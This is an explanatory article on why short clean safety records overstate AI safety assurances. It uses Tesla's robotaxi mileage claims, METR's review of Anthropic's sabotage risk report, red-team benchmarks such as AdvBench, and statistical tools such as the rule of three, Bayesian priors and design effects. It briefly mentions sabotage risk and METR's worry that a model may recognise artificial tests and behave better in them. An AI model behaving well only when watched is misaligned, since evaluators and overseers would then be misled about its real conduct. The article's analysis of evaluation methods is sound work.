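# Overconfidence in AI safety assurances based on few deployments

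## What a clean safety record is taken to show

A safety assurance is a statement that a system's chance of causing a specified harm is acceptably low. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators give such assurances about AI systems, and many rest partly on a clean record, meaning a series of tests or deployments in which nobody observed the harm. A clean record is evidence of safety, but a short one is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fairly dangerous system will often complete a small number of trials without causing the harm.

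On 22 July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI software at the carmaker Tesla, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles in six cities with no safety monitor aboard and "zero notable incidents". Elluswamy said any reports concerned other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. Elluswamy took the figure as proof that a car can drive safely with cameras alone, without the laser sensors (lidar) that rivals fit, Fox Business reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. On the same call Tesla (2026) described the record as "a huge validation" of its entire approach to AI and forecast that weekly mileage would keep growing at a double-digit rate for the rest of the year.

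The other assurance came in March from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had written a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without major incidents or dramatic new displays of capability. METR used this record much more carefully than Tesla used its own. It treated the record as one consideration among many and stated openly how it affected its judgement, but its reasoning still follows the same steps.

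### Trials as coin tosses

Tossing a bent coin illustrates most of the vocabulary. The coin nearly always lands heads, and tails represents the failure. Each toss is a trial, one independent opportunity for the failure to occur. A trial might be a prompt for a chatbot or a mile for a robotaxi. The failure rate is the chance of tails on any one toss, which people can't observe directly and have to estimate from the tosses they see. Exposure is the total number of tosses.

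Tosses are independent when the result of one has no bearing on the result of another. If twenty coins are glued into two blocks of ten, tossing them gives only two independent trials, because each block lands as one piece. Similarly, a thousand rewordings of a single test prompt give far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

Suppose that twenty tosses give twenty heads. A coin that fails once in a thousand tosses will produce such a run 98 percent of the time, and one that fails once in ten will produce it 12 percent of the time. The run makes high failure rates less believable, especially the highest ones, but it doesn't settle which coin was tossed. At a failure rate of about 14 percent, the chance of twenty straight heads falls to 5 percent, so statisticians would give 14 percent as the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

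That 95 percent describes the method's reliability. Someone who used it to compute bounds for a large number of coins would put the bound at or above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 percent probability that this particular coin fails less than 14 percent of the time. Calculating that probability would require stating what one believed about the coin's failure rate before the first toss.

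That earlier belief is called the prior probability, and the belief after seeing the evidence is the posterior probability. For example, a mint might make sound coins, which fail once in a thousand tosses, and faulty coins, which fail once in ten. If half of its coins are faulty, twenty tosses without a failure lower the probability that a given coin is faulty from 50 percent to 11 percent. If nine in ten are faulty, the same twenty tosses lower it from 90 percent to only 53 percent. The record and its 95 percent upper bound are the same in both cases, but in the second the coin is still slightly more likely to be faulty than sound.

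Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A coin appraiser who says she is 90 percent sure that a coin is genuine, and says this about hundreds of coins, is well calibrated if about 90 percent of them are genuine and overconfident if only 60 percent are. This is easy to check for coins, but someone who calls the risk of an AI catastrophe "very low" makes few such statements, and it may take years to find out whether one was right.

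### Four inferences

Between "nothing went wrong" and "this is safe" lie four separate inferences, and an assurance can fail at any of them.

One inference from a clean record is that the failure rate is low, but such a record is consistent with a wide range of rates, some of them unacceptable. Tesla's statement suggests that serious incidents are rare per mile, and METR treated weeks without a major incident as a sign that Claude Opus 4.6 seldom or never does anything gravely harmful. Human drivers in North America have a major collision about once every 699,000 miles, according to TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab*, so ordinary drivers would often match a clean record of 380,000 miles.

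The July statement also depends on what is counted. Tesla decides which incidents are "notable", and the word "unsupervised" excludes all miles driven with a monitor aboard. Monitors rode in the cars for most of the period covered by Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The July statement may still be true, but the clean record it describes is selected from a longer and less clean one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging robots and other physical AI systems, lists several reasons besides safety why a system can have no recorded harm: limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting and chance.

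Even an accurate rate describes only the system that ran, in the places and conditions where it ran. An assurance is about what happens next, so it is an error to keep citing the old rate after the system or its conditions have changed. Tesla had opened its service in two of the six cities, Orlando and Tampa, only the day before the call, and Elluswamy expected the company to launch in whole states at a time before long. The cars were already running early versions of new driving software, which included about 40 percent of the planned improvements, and Tesla intended to put the same software into the Cybercab, a new vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. In METR's case, the record of the quiet weeks applies to the users, tools and safeguards of that time.

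Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight Cybercab crashes in reports to the US road safety regulator by mid-November, about two months after the vehicle began carrying the public. Four involved fully autonomous cars and four cars under human supervision. Most were minor, and in some another vehicle hit the Cybercab, so they are poor evidence that the Cybercab is dangerous. But no one could have used the "zero notable incidents" in July to estimate how many crashes to expect.

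The next inference is from a failure rate to total harm. Expected harm is the failure rate multiplied by exposure and by severity, the average harm per failure. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on the July call that robotaxi mileage was growing by more than 10 percent a week. At 10 percent a week, mileage would grow about 140-fold in a year, and so would the number of failures if the failure rate stayed constant. In METR's case, severity is the larger worry. Weeks of ordinary use can show that moderately bad events are uncommon, but they reveal little about a single event that would do more harm than all the others combined, because such events are rare and a short record will nearly always miss them.

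The last step is from having a safety argument to concluding that it is true. Every assurance depends on the assumptions that the trials were independent, that someone would have logged a failure, and that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. The 95 percent in the coin example covers only the luck of the tosses, not the possibility that the thing under test doesn't behave like a coin. Even if the 380,000 miles behind Tesla's "huge validation" did establish a low crash rate, it would take a further argument to show that the company's whole approach to AI is sound.

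Safety engineers try to expose such assumptions by writing a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The method entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest on the developer having found nothing wrong by the time of release. They point out that in aerospace, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions taken throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Testing is one step in that argument. The criticism is fair, but aerospace engineers understand how a wing fails far better than anyone understands how a language model does. AI developers rely on test records partly because they have less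 evidence about how their systems can fail.

### Why the problem is sharper for AI

None of these difficulties is peculiar to AI. Three features of the technology make them worse.

Developers often replace an AI model within months, before it has built up a long safety record, whereas an aircraft type may fly for decades and add to its record each year with essentially the same design. The new model may also differ from the old one in ways that matter. METR judged the changes in scale and training between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 large enough that the older model's behaviour could not give strong assurance about the newer one.

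The worst harms from AI have few or no precedents, so nobody has a count of past catastrophes on which to base a prior probability. Two careful people can therefore start with very different estimates and still disagree widely after seeing the same record. The list of harms to look for is also incomplete. Engineers traditionally list a system's hazards before anyone operates it, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only after testing under conditions close to deployment. A record can be free of every listed harm and still provide no evidence about a harm that nobody thought to list.

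Use can also grow a thousandfold or more after testing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If a failure strikes one user in ten million in any given week, a week's trial with 10,000 users has about one chance in a thousand of detecting it. Among 700 million users, it would strike about 70 people every week. The trial's clean record would still be accurate, and its organisers would have made no mistake. Robotaxi use is growing quickly from a smaller base. According to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla's driverless cars covered 558,000 miles in their best week up to mid-October, more than the whole record that Elluswamy had presented in July.

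### Why people still rely on records

A clean record still has some value as evidence. In the example of the mint, twenty tosses cut the probability of a faulty coin from 50 percent to 11 percent, and a longer run would have cut it further. Records from real use also have an advantage over laboratory tests, because nobody staged the situations they cover. METR's main worry about Anthropic's tests was that a model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave better in it than it otherwise would. Failures may go unnoticed in ordinary use, but it is often the only evidence about how a system behaves under real conditions.

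Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Someone who has to decide this month will use the existing record, and is right to do so.

A safety record can support strong claims when it reflects enough exposure, as it does for Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator. Waymo (2026) compared more than 220 million fully autonomous miles, driven through the end of March, with human driving in the same areas over the same period. Waymo's cars were involved in 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag deployed. The analysis is the company's own and covers only the cities where it operates. It is still much stronger evidence than Tesla's, partly because it covers more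 miles and partly because it includes crashes, which let Waymo estimate a crash rate and compare it with the human rate instead of pointing to an absence of crashes.

A count of failures is of little use without a count of the opportunities to fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, urges those who deploy them to record how many tasks the systems attempted, declined, handed to a human or had to reverse, and how severe the failures were. Companies do not always publish even the simplest of these figures in usable form. On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included miles driven under human supervision or during testing on public roads before paid rides began.

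## Calculating the failure rate a clean record leaves possible

After twenty straight heads, the upper bound on the coin's failure rate was about 14 percent. The same calculation works for a clean record of any length. If each trial fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the smaller this probability. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which it drops to 5 percent:

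(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a series of n trials would come out clean less than one time in twenty.

Statisticians approximate this formula with a shortcut called the rule of three. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n.

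| Clean trials (n) | Rule of three (3/n) | Exact bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 520 | 0.577% | 0.574% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The shortcut always gives a higher figure than the exact formula, but from about 30 trials the difference rarely matters. With very few trials, the shortcut can give impossible figures. For two clean trials it gives 150 percent, while the exact bound is 78 percent.

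Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) presented the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They imagined a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, which causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk, twelve times the risk of the old one. The old agent would also have a 78 percent chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the clean record gives little reason to switch.

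In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule of three whenever they read of a zero complication rate or had not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. They recommended using it for samples of more than 30 patients. In *A Look at the Rule of Three*, Jovanovic and Levy (1997) examined how accurate the rule is in smaller samples and proposed alternatives, including a Bayesian version, 3/(n + 1).

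### One-sided bounds and other confidence levels

The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, so the whole 5 percent allowance for error covers the chance of setting the limit too low. A two-sided 95 percent interval allows 2.5 percent for error at each end. After a clean record the lower end is zero, and no failure rate can be below zero, so the allowance at that end is unused. The upper end rises from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. Statistical software often reports the two-sided interval by default, so two people can get different limits from the same record because they used different kinds of interval.

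The numerator is 2.3 for 90 percent confidence, 4.6 for 99 percent and 6.9 for 99.9 percent. Moving from 95 to 99 percent confidence therefore takes only about 1.5 times as many trials, if none of them fails.

Some people avoid an estimate of zero after n trials without a failure by assuming that the next trial will fail, which gives 1/(n + 1). Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, calculated that this figure works as an upper bound with only 63 percent confidence. Scholz also raised a harder problem. If a method gives a bound of one in a million at 95 percent confidence, the bound may be too low one time in twenty, and it is unclear how to weigh that chance against the one in a million. Scholz knew of no research that had settled this.

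### Records with a few failures

The same reasoning works after a few failures. With k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures drops to 5 percent. The lower bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing k or more drops to 5 percent. A two-sided 95 percent interval uses 2.5 percent for each bound instead. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because its coverage never falls below the stated confidence level.

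*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied it to Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic had tried 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave a more harmful answer than a standard refusal. The observed rate is 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. The upper end is still about nine times the lower end, but the four failures put the lower end above zero, where a clean record would have left it at zero.

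The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events over a given amount of exposure, is more convenient when use is measured in miles or hours, because it doesn't require deciding how many miles or hours make up one trial. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is 3.0 divided by the exposure if no events occurred. The 3.0 becomes 4.7 for one event, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

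A claim Tesla made in 2016 shows how little a single event can establish. In May of that year, a driver in Florida died when a Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran under a tractor-trailer. In a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016), Tesla called this the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot and noted that Americans suffer one road death every 94 million miles. The Christian Science Monitor's *How safe is Tesla Autopilot?* said the clear implication was that driving with Autopilot is 38 percent safer.

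For one observed death, the two-sided 95 percent Poisson interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected deaths. Over 130 million miles, that is a rate between one death per 5 billion miles and one per 23 million. At these limits, Autopilot would be more than fifty times safer than the average American vehicle or about four times as dangerous. A fleet with exactly the average death rate would have a 60 percent chance of one death or none over that distance.

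Tesla nevertheless claimed "a statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving. The death count can't support that claim, and the statement gave no other figures that could. Bob Wallace, who had alerted CleanTechnica to the news, pointed out that there was "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement". The blog Better Embedded System SW (2016) took all of Tesla's numbers as accurate and still concluded that the company had "a really long way to go" to show that Autopilot was as safe as a normal vehicle.

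Even without the death, the comparison would not have shown a death rate below the national one. The upper bound after 130 million miles with no deaths is one death per 43 million miles, more than twice the national rate. A fleet with an average death rate would produce such a record about one time in four.

### Why ordinary error bars vanish

Instead of these methods, many researchers who report error bars take the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The true failure rate, p, is unknown, so they substitute the observed rate. After a clean record the observed rate is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the result is "0 percent, plus or minus 0", whether there were ten trials or ten million.

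Medical safety studies face the same problem. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals*, a 1997 paper in *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, warned that the usual approximate methods for calculating confidence intervals do not work when a study has no adverse events, and that such studies often reported no interval.

The problem has come back with language models because good tests of advanced abilities are expensive and often contain only tens or hundreds of questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) showed that the error bars for some models had zero width on a tool-use test of 20 questions. They also simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with known true success rates. Even at 100 questions, the standard "95 percent" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap,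 which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing from the observed results, also performed badly. It can't estimate the uncertainty in a clean record, because redrawing from results with no failures never produces a failure.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 approximation that works well in small samples. After 20 clean trials, both reach up to about 16 percent. Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper-Pearson interval, which reaches 17 percent, wider than necessary, but Scholz prefers it for accidents because of that extra width. Scholz's preference seems better for a safety assurance, but the choice matters far less than avoiding an interval of zero width.

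### Bayesian estimates

Bayesian methods start from a prior probability, which must now cover every possible failure rate, not just the two kinds of coin from the mint.

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible before any trials. Averaged over those rates, the chance of n clean trials is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more trials will be clean after n clean ones, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m is 1, the chance of failure on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.

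When m equals n, the formula gives just over one half. Under a uniform prior, a second run of the same length as a clean pilot therefore has only about a 50 percent chance of being clean, whether the pilot had fifty trials or fifty thousand. If the full deployment has a hundred times as many trials as the pilot, the chance of no failures is about 1 percent.

The Jeffreys prior is a common alternative to the uniform prior. It gives extra weight to rates near 0 and near 100 percent, and statisticians like it because the answer doesn't depend on whether they express the rate as a probability or as odds. After n trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next trial under this prior is 0.5/(n + 1), roughly half of Laplace's figure.

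Suppose that a developer has released ten models without a serious incident, and that the releases were independent trials with the same failure rate, which is a generous assumption.

| Method | Result | What the figure means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact 95% upper bound | 26% | The highest failure rate that ten clean releases do not rule out |
| Laplace (uniform prior) | 8.3% | The chance that the next release fails, if all rates were equally plausible beforehand |
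| Jeffreys prior | 4.5% | The chance that the next release fails, if very low and very high rates were more plausible beforehand |

A critic could cite 26 percent and the developer 4.5 percent, and both would have calculated correctly. Much of the gap arises because 26 percent is a worst case and 4.5 percent is a best guess. But Laplace's uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior also give different best guesses about the same event, and ten releases are too few to show which prior is more sensible. With 95 percent probability, the failure rate is below 24 percent under the uniform prior and below 17 percent under the Jeffreys prior.

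Neither prior allows for a system that cannot fail. A person who began with even odds that the developer's releases are perfectly safe, and otherwise held a uniform prior, would now put the chance of ten more clean releases at 96 percent, compared with 52 percent under Laplace's formula. I suspect many disputes over short safety records arise from different priors about whether a system can fail at all, which the two sides seldom state.

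Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that both standard priors are unrealistic because each puts half of its weight on failure rates above 50 percent, which nobody believes of a contrast agent. For the 167 patients, they chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk of 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the new risk was below 0.75 percent. After the clean record, their upper limit was 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the 1.8 percent from the rule of three. Most of that reduction comes from what they assumed about the new agent before any patient received it. This is reasonable when the two agents are similar and doctors have measured the old one's risk well. An AI harm with no precedent has no such figure to start from, so a low estimate may reflect little more than optimistic assumptions.

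Winkler and colleagues also show that an upper bound isn't always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gives 5.3 percent. The upper bound assumes more false positives, which makes the disorder look less likely. Similarly, someone who overestimates the false-alarm rate of an alarm monitoring an AI system could be too quick to dismiss its first warning.

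### Tesla's 380,000 miles

In July 2026, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 8 notable incidents per million miles, or one every 127,000 miles. How reassuring that is depends on what counts as notable.

If "failure" means a death, the record is almost no evidence of safety. In 2016 Tesla cited an American average of one death per 94 million miles, or about 0.011 per million miles. The upper bound is about 740 times that rate. A fleet as safe as human drivers would complete 380,000 miles without a death 99.6 percent of the time, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still do so 96 percent of the time.

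Less serious events are more common, so their absence is more informative. TechRadar gave a rate of one major collision per 699,000 miles for human drivers. At that rate, a human fleet would drive 380,000 miles without a major collision 58 percent of the time. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* (2026) used a higher crash rate and got 35 percent. By its calculation, Tesla would need nearly three times as many clean miles to show that its cars crash less often than people do.

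Elluswamy did not define "notable". In April, the claim had been "zero incidents", according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* pointed to at least 17 incidents in government documents by May, though some may have involved cars with a monitor aboard. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Tesla has withheld its crash descriptions from federal reports as confidential business information (Fortune, 2026). With so few miles, if just one of the excluded incidents belonged in the count, the upper bound would rise from 8 to 12.5 per million miles, and with three it would be 20.

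Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in September, about six weeks after the July call, and announced 10 million miles in December. Even if all 10 million were unsupervised and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would still be 28 times the human rate.

### False certification and the weight of a clean result

An evaluator can also calculate how often a dangerous system would pass. False certification occurs when a system whose true failure rate is too high passes as safe because the test happened to show no failures. For a system with failure rate p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n, the same expression as before.

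Kaur calculated the failure rate that a perfect score leaves possible on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts for testing whether a model will produce harmful output. If the prompts are treated as independent, which makes the test seem more informative than it is, a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 59 percent chance of a perfect score.

How far a clean result should change anyone's mind also depends on how often an acceptable model would produce one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 means it is strong evidence of safety.

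Kaur compares a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. If the more dangerous model gives one harmful answer per thousand prompts, it passes 59 percent of the time and the safer one passes 77 percent of the time, so the ratio of the first pass rate to the second is 0.77. The last column below shows how a pass changes the beliefs of someone who started out thinking the two models equally likely.

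| Harm rate of the more dangerous model | Its chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Probability that the model is the more dangerous one, after a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 49.9% |

In the top row, a model that fails once in a hundred prompts would produce about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing none would be surprising, and the clean result cuts the odds of danger almost fourteenfold. Critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether overlook this. But a clean result on the same 520 prompts gives an evaluator almost no information about a harm that occurs once in ten thousand.

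Kaur adds that, at a rate of one in a hundred, a clean result is 1.4 times as strong evidence as a single harmful answer. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the safer model. The more dangerous model would give five harmful answers on average, so a single one is fewer than that model would usually give. At one in a thousand, a single harmful answer points towards danger and is 1.7 times as strong evidence as a clean result. At one in ten thousand, it is about 26 times as strong.

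The likelihood ratio also depends on the safer model chosen for comparison. If that model never fails, the ratio for a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.59 instead of 0.77 when the dangerous model fails once in a thousand prompts, and the result would lower the probability of danger from 50 to 37 percent. An evaluator who calls a clean result strong evidence therefore has to state both the failure rate it is meant to exclude and the rate that would be acceptable. Without both rates, the result supports only an upper bound on the failure rate, which for 520 clean prompts is one harmful answer in 174.

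## Counting the independent trials in the record

The bound of one harmful answer in 174 depends on counting AdvBench's 520 prompts as 520 independent trials. That count is generous, because builders of such benchmarks usually write many prompts from a modest number of templates. Before calculating any bound, an evaluator has to decide which event counts as a failure, how to measure exposure and what makes up one trial. An evaluator who decides these after seeing the results can choose the definitions that make the results look best.

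### Fixing the event and the exposure

Whether a crash counts against a driver-assistance system can depend on how long before impact the system was last active. The Office of Senator Markey criticised Tesla for counting a crash against its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was active at impact or within the five seconds before. NHTSA (2017), the US road safety regulator, used 15 seconds when it reviewed crashes involving Autopilot. If a driver takes control from the system ten seconds before a crash, the crash counts as a failure under the 15-second definition but not under the five-second one.

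Some supporters of robotaxis also want to exclude crashes that the robotaxi didn't cause. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, imagines a robotaxi that brakes so unexpectedly that human drivers keep running into the back of it. None of these crashes would be its fault, but its total crash rate could be twice that of human drivers. Koopman prefers to count deaths per mile regardless of fault and to divide each death equally among the vehicles involved. By this method, Waymo's fleet had accumulated 0.47 deaths from two crashes at about 100 million miles, compared with an expected 0.63 to 0.7 for human drivers. Koopman considered this far too little data for confidence about the long-term rate. Someone who counts only at-fault crashes might describe the same miles as free of fatal crashes.

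Data on miles driven can be harder to find than data on crashes. The federal database of crashes involving automated vehicles contains no mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Waymo publishes its own mileage and other companies do not, so researchers can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Even for Waymo, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had to discard about a quarter of the crash reports before comparing the company with human drivers. Some were duplicates, some described crashes off public roads, and others described crashes that a human driver would not have reported to the police.

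### How missing miles made Autosteer look safer

In January 2017 NHTSA closed its investigation of the Florida death that had prompted Tesla's claim about 130 million miles. The agency reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars "dropped by almost 40 percent" after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. To calculate the rate, it divided the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by mileage that Tesla supplied. It found 86 such crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after, so the rate fell from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles. It published neither the crash counts nor the mileage.

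According to a footnote, the figures covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. Tesla still cited the report after another fatal crash in March 2018. The agency then called its own work a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018).

Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland research firm, sued for the data and obtained it in November 2018. In *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), the firm traced the 40 percent figure to missing mileage. NHTSA had asked for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead gave the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. For most cars, at least one of these readings was missing or the two were far apart.

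| Cars | Readings around installation | Crashes and miles before Autosteer | Crashes and miles after Autosteer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,714 | Both, and identical | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| 8,881 | Both, with a gap between them | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| 14,260 | Only the later one | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| 14,791 | Neither | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

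NHTSA counted unknown miles as zero. In the last two groups, it counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but no miles, which inflated the "before" rate. Leaving out just those 18 crashes shrinks the fall in the crash rate from 39 percent to about 22 percent. In the second group, NHTSA ignored all the miles between the two readings, which came to 2.6 times the "before" miles it counted. Most of the ignored miles were driven by cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer, so the omission again inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate.

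Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete mileage, and their crash rate rose by 59 percent. Tesla objected that the reanalysis had dismissed the rest of the 43,781 cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. This is a fair objection to relying on the 59 percent, but the claimed 40 percent improvement depends on the cars with missing mileage. Quality Control Systems Corp. also had doubts about the complete data, because its statistical model showed that cars that covered more miles were less likely to crash, the opposite of what one would expect. One possible explanation is that crashed cars spent time off the road for repairs. The data therefore don't establish that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, but they don't support the claimed improvement either.

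### Choosing the unit

Miles are at least a natural unit for cars. A language model offers several possible units, and each answers a different question.

| One trial is | Question it can answer | Common reason that trials are not independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prompt | On what share of requests like these can the model fail? | Many prompts come from one template |
| A response | How often will someone receive a harmful answer? | Several responses answer the same prompt |
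| A user | What share of people will encounter a failure? | Users copy methods from each other |
| A red-team campaign | How often does a determined attacker succeed? | Testers share tools and ideas |
| A model release | How often does a developer release a dangerous model? | Successive models share data and training methods |

Campaigns are the easiest to miscount. An expert tester might send a model a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial because an early wrong guess about the model's weaknesses can misdirect all the later probes. If none succeeds, treating the probes as independent gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 3 percent on the chance that the next probe succeeds. Treating the campaign as one trial gives a bound of 95 percent on the chance that the next campaign succeeds. A second trial would require a different tester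 to start over with no knowledge of the first attempt. For an automated attack, a rerun with a new random seed would also count.

One campaign can still be valuable. Suppose that a method of attack succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed attack then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much, if the dangerous model fails once in a thousand prompts and the acceptable one half as often. The percentages are invented for illustration. An evaluator using this argument would have to measure the method's success on a model already known to be dangerous.

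The Claude 2 result shows how prompts can be confused with responses. The interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent applies to prompts, of which 4 out of 328 failed. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to fail a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them, but Anthropic did not publish the number needed to calculate it. It did report that about half the responses to one of the four prompts were harmful, which suggests that the five responses were far from independent. Anthropic's public announcement, *Claude 2*, described the model as "2x better" than its predecessor at giving harmless responses, without giving the number of failures or trials.

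Kaur also reviewed nine documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published about their models between 2023 and 2025. Only one result in the nine documents included exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. No result included the information needed to judge how correlated the trials were.

Some newer disclosures at least make the unit clear. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Checking each session for eight behaviours does not make 32,800 trials. A rate per session is also not comparable with a rate per response.

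### What correlated trials are worth

Statisticians have a standard correction for trials that come in clusters, such as rewordings of one prompt. It uses the intraclass correlation, r, which is the share of the total variation in results that lies between clusters instead of within them. At r = 0, two results from the same cluster are no more alike than any other two. At r = 1, every result in a cluster is the same. With m trials per cluster, the correction is:

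design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective sample size = number of trials ÷ design effect

Kaur gives the example of 25 prompts per template with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the prompts carry about 29 percent as much information as the same number of independent prompts. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. If clusters differ in size, their average size is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

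Adding trials to the same clusters soon helps very little, because each cluster counts as at most 1/r independent trials, however large m becomes. At r = 0.1, a million rewordings of one prompt count as at most ten independent trials.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on three common language model tests. One, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The design effect is the square of that figure, about 9.3, so the test is equivalent to roughly 1,000 independent questions. The design effect was about 3.5 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.2 for RACE-H, another reading test.

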